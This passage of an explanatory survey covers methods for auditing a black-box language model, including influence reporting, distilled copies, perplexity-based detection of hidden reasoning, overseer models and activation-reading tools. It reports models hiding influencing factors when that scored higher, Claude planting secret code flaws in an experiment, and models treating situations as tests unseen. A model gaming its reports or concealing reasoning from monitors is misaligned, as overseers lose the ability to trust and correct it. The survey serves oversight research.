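An honest report makes the first term in the square brackets zero, but the second remains because the estimate is noisy. If the chance of a test rises with the reported influence, a verifier can avoid the penalty altogether by reporting that nothing influenced it. Zhang and colleagues told five commercial models how the scoring worked, and the models almost always switched between reporting honestly and hiding factors according to which scored higher. Reserving some tests for factors chosen regardless of the report removes this incentive to hide factors.

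Testing three replacements for each of ten factors would take 30 checks and cost 15 cents, at half a cent per check for the contract verifier. The same method can give direct evidence about the checked model, because it requires only API access. Those 30 tests would cost $1.50 at 5 cents an answer. If the model changes its answer to sixty days when the amendment names the supplier more clearly, it had probably read the original amendment but misapplied it. The company should also repeat the original question several times, since the answer might vary even when the contract stays the same. Changing one factor at a time can miss reasons that depend on two passages together.

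### Comparing a copy of the model with the truth

An experiment on one contract doesn't show what the checked model does in general. An older method looks for patterns across many predictions by training a copy simple enough for a person to read. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, developed it for secret risk scores, such as those that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It needs only a set of past cases with the scores and the real outcomes:

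1. Train a transparent model to reproduce the secret scores from the facts of each case.
2. Train a second model of the same type, on the same cases and facts, to predict the real outcomes.
3. Compare how much each fact contributes in the two models.

The transparent models add up a separate contribution from each fact:

*prediction* = *h*<sub>0</sub> + *h*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + *h*<sub>2</sub>(*x*<sub>2</sub>) + …

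Here *x*<sub>1</sub> might be a person's age, and *h*<sub>1</sub> is a curve that a reader can plot and read. Some versions add terms for pairs of facts. If a fact contributes more in the copy of the secret score than in the model of outcomes, the secret score seems to give it too much weight.

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on scores whose workings were at least partly known. For a simple score that gave three facts 3, 1 and 1 points, the copy recovered those numbers exactly and gave every other fact zero. For a Chicago police score, it correctly gave no importance to the eight facts the police said they didn't use. They then examined COMPAS, a proprietary score for reoffending. Previous offences had a similar effect on the score and on the real outcomes. But compared with those outcomes, the score was too low for men and too high for women and African Americans, and the recorded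 outcomes may themselves reflect past discrimination.

These findings about COMPAS are only as reliable as the copy, which was typically off by about two points on a ten-point scale. Random forests, which are more complex, did no better. The copy's errors were slightly correlated with those of the outcome model, which suggests that COMPAS used some information that helps predict reoffending but was missing from the data. The other three scores in the study showed little or no such correlation.

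The contract company could apply the method to the notice questions among its 1,000 labelled answers. It would record facts such as the number of amendments, the length of the file and the type of contract. From these facts, one model would predict whether the checked model gives the notice period in the original clause, and another would predict whether that period is correct. Suppose an amendment lowers the chance that the original period is correct from 98% to 40%, but lowers the chance that the checked model gives it only from 97% to 85%. That would be good evidence that the checked model regularly gives amendments too little weight.

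A transparent student trained to copy the checked model's answers still wouldn't show whether that model overlooks amendments or misreads them. The copy may also be poor, because the checked model reads the full wording, which a short list of facts can't capture. This method differs from distilling a verifier because the student's structure is evidence about the model whose answers it copies, whereas a verifier's critiques don't copy anything the checked model did.

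### Flagging steps that a smaller model can't predict

If the API returns the reasoning trace, the company can look for gaps in it. In *Efficiently Detecting Hidden Reasoning with a Small Predictor Model*, Ivanova, Wong and colleagues start from the idea that a trace with missing steps should be harder to predict. They had the open model QwQ-32B predict what came next in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning on programming problems.

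The cheaper of their two methods measures surprise at each token, using a quantity called perplexity:

*perplexity* = exp[−(1/*N*) × Σ log *q*(*token*<sub>*t*</sub> | *earlier tokens*)]

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *q* is the probability the predictor gave each one. High perplexity means the trace was hard to predict. In the other method, the predictor writes the next sentence and Claude judges whether it matches the real one. A trace gets a low score if few predictions match.

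To imitate hidden reasoning, the researchers told Claude to plant a secret flaw in its code, then removed the parts of the trace that discussed the flaw. Perplexity was not much better than chance at telling these edited traces from honest ones. The sentence method ranked a random edited trace as more suspicious than a random honest one 92.5% of the time, but it takes much more compute because every sentence requires a prediction and a judgment by a large model.

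The edited traces may be easier to detect than reasoning that a model never wrote down. Ivanova and colleagues used only programming problems, and they chose the thresholds for flagging a trace after seeing the results. Something harmless, such as an unusual question, could also make a trace hard to predict.

On the contract question, the method might distinguish two explanations for "thirty days". If the trace quotes the amendment but ends with "thirty days", the predictor's answer would probably be "sixty", and the mismatch would suggest an unwritten step, such as deciding that the amendment covers another supplier. The company would still have to work out what that step was. If the trace mentions only clause 12, the predictor's answer would also be "thirty days", so the method would flag nothing.

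### Overseers and tools that read internal activity

All these methods require someone to design an experiment for each question. In *Foundation Models for Oversight* (July 2026), the research organisation Transluce proposes training an overseer to do this. Transluce wants to run a very large number of experiments on one model, each written as a short program, and train the overseer to predict the results. After further training, the overseer could answer a question asked in ordinary language with a program that defines the question precisely and examples that should satisfy it. The person who asked could then run the program to check the examples.

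For example, the company might ask, "In which contracts does the model overlook amendments?" The overseer could write a program that creates pairs of contracts differing only in an amendment, asks the model the same question about both, and counts how often the answer stays the same. The overseer might suggest that the problem is worst when the amendment is in a side letter. The company could run the program to check this rather than trust the overseer.

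The proposal has no results yet. It calls for about 100,000 programs with 10,000 inputs each, or a billion runs. If each run needed just one answer at the contract company's price of 5 cents, the total would be $50 million, which only a developer or a large research group could afford. Transluce acknowledges that finding suitably varied inputs is an unsolved problem. Many of the programs use language models as judges, so running them gives a definite result that may still be wrong. The contract company could write the single program about amendments now, without an overseer.

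Developers can also look inside the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Anthropic that translates hidden states into text. One model turns a hidden state into a description, and another tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the hidden state. Training does not directly require the description to be true or readable, though the descriptions became more informative as training continued. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, researchers used the tool to find cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so in its output. They corroborated these findings with other methods.

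Such tools are becoming more important because written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. Lindsey (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces are harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey writes that this concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect a model's internal activity.

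The contract company has no access to the checked model's hidden states, but it could apply such a tool to its own verifier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and finished versions for some open models. Applying the tool might show whether the verifier's hidden states reflect the amendment when it rejects "thirty days". The company should treat the tool's description as a hypothesis and test it by removing the amendment, because the description is also written by a model.
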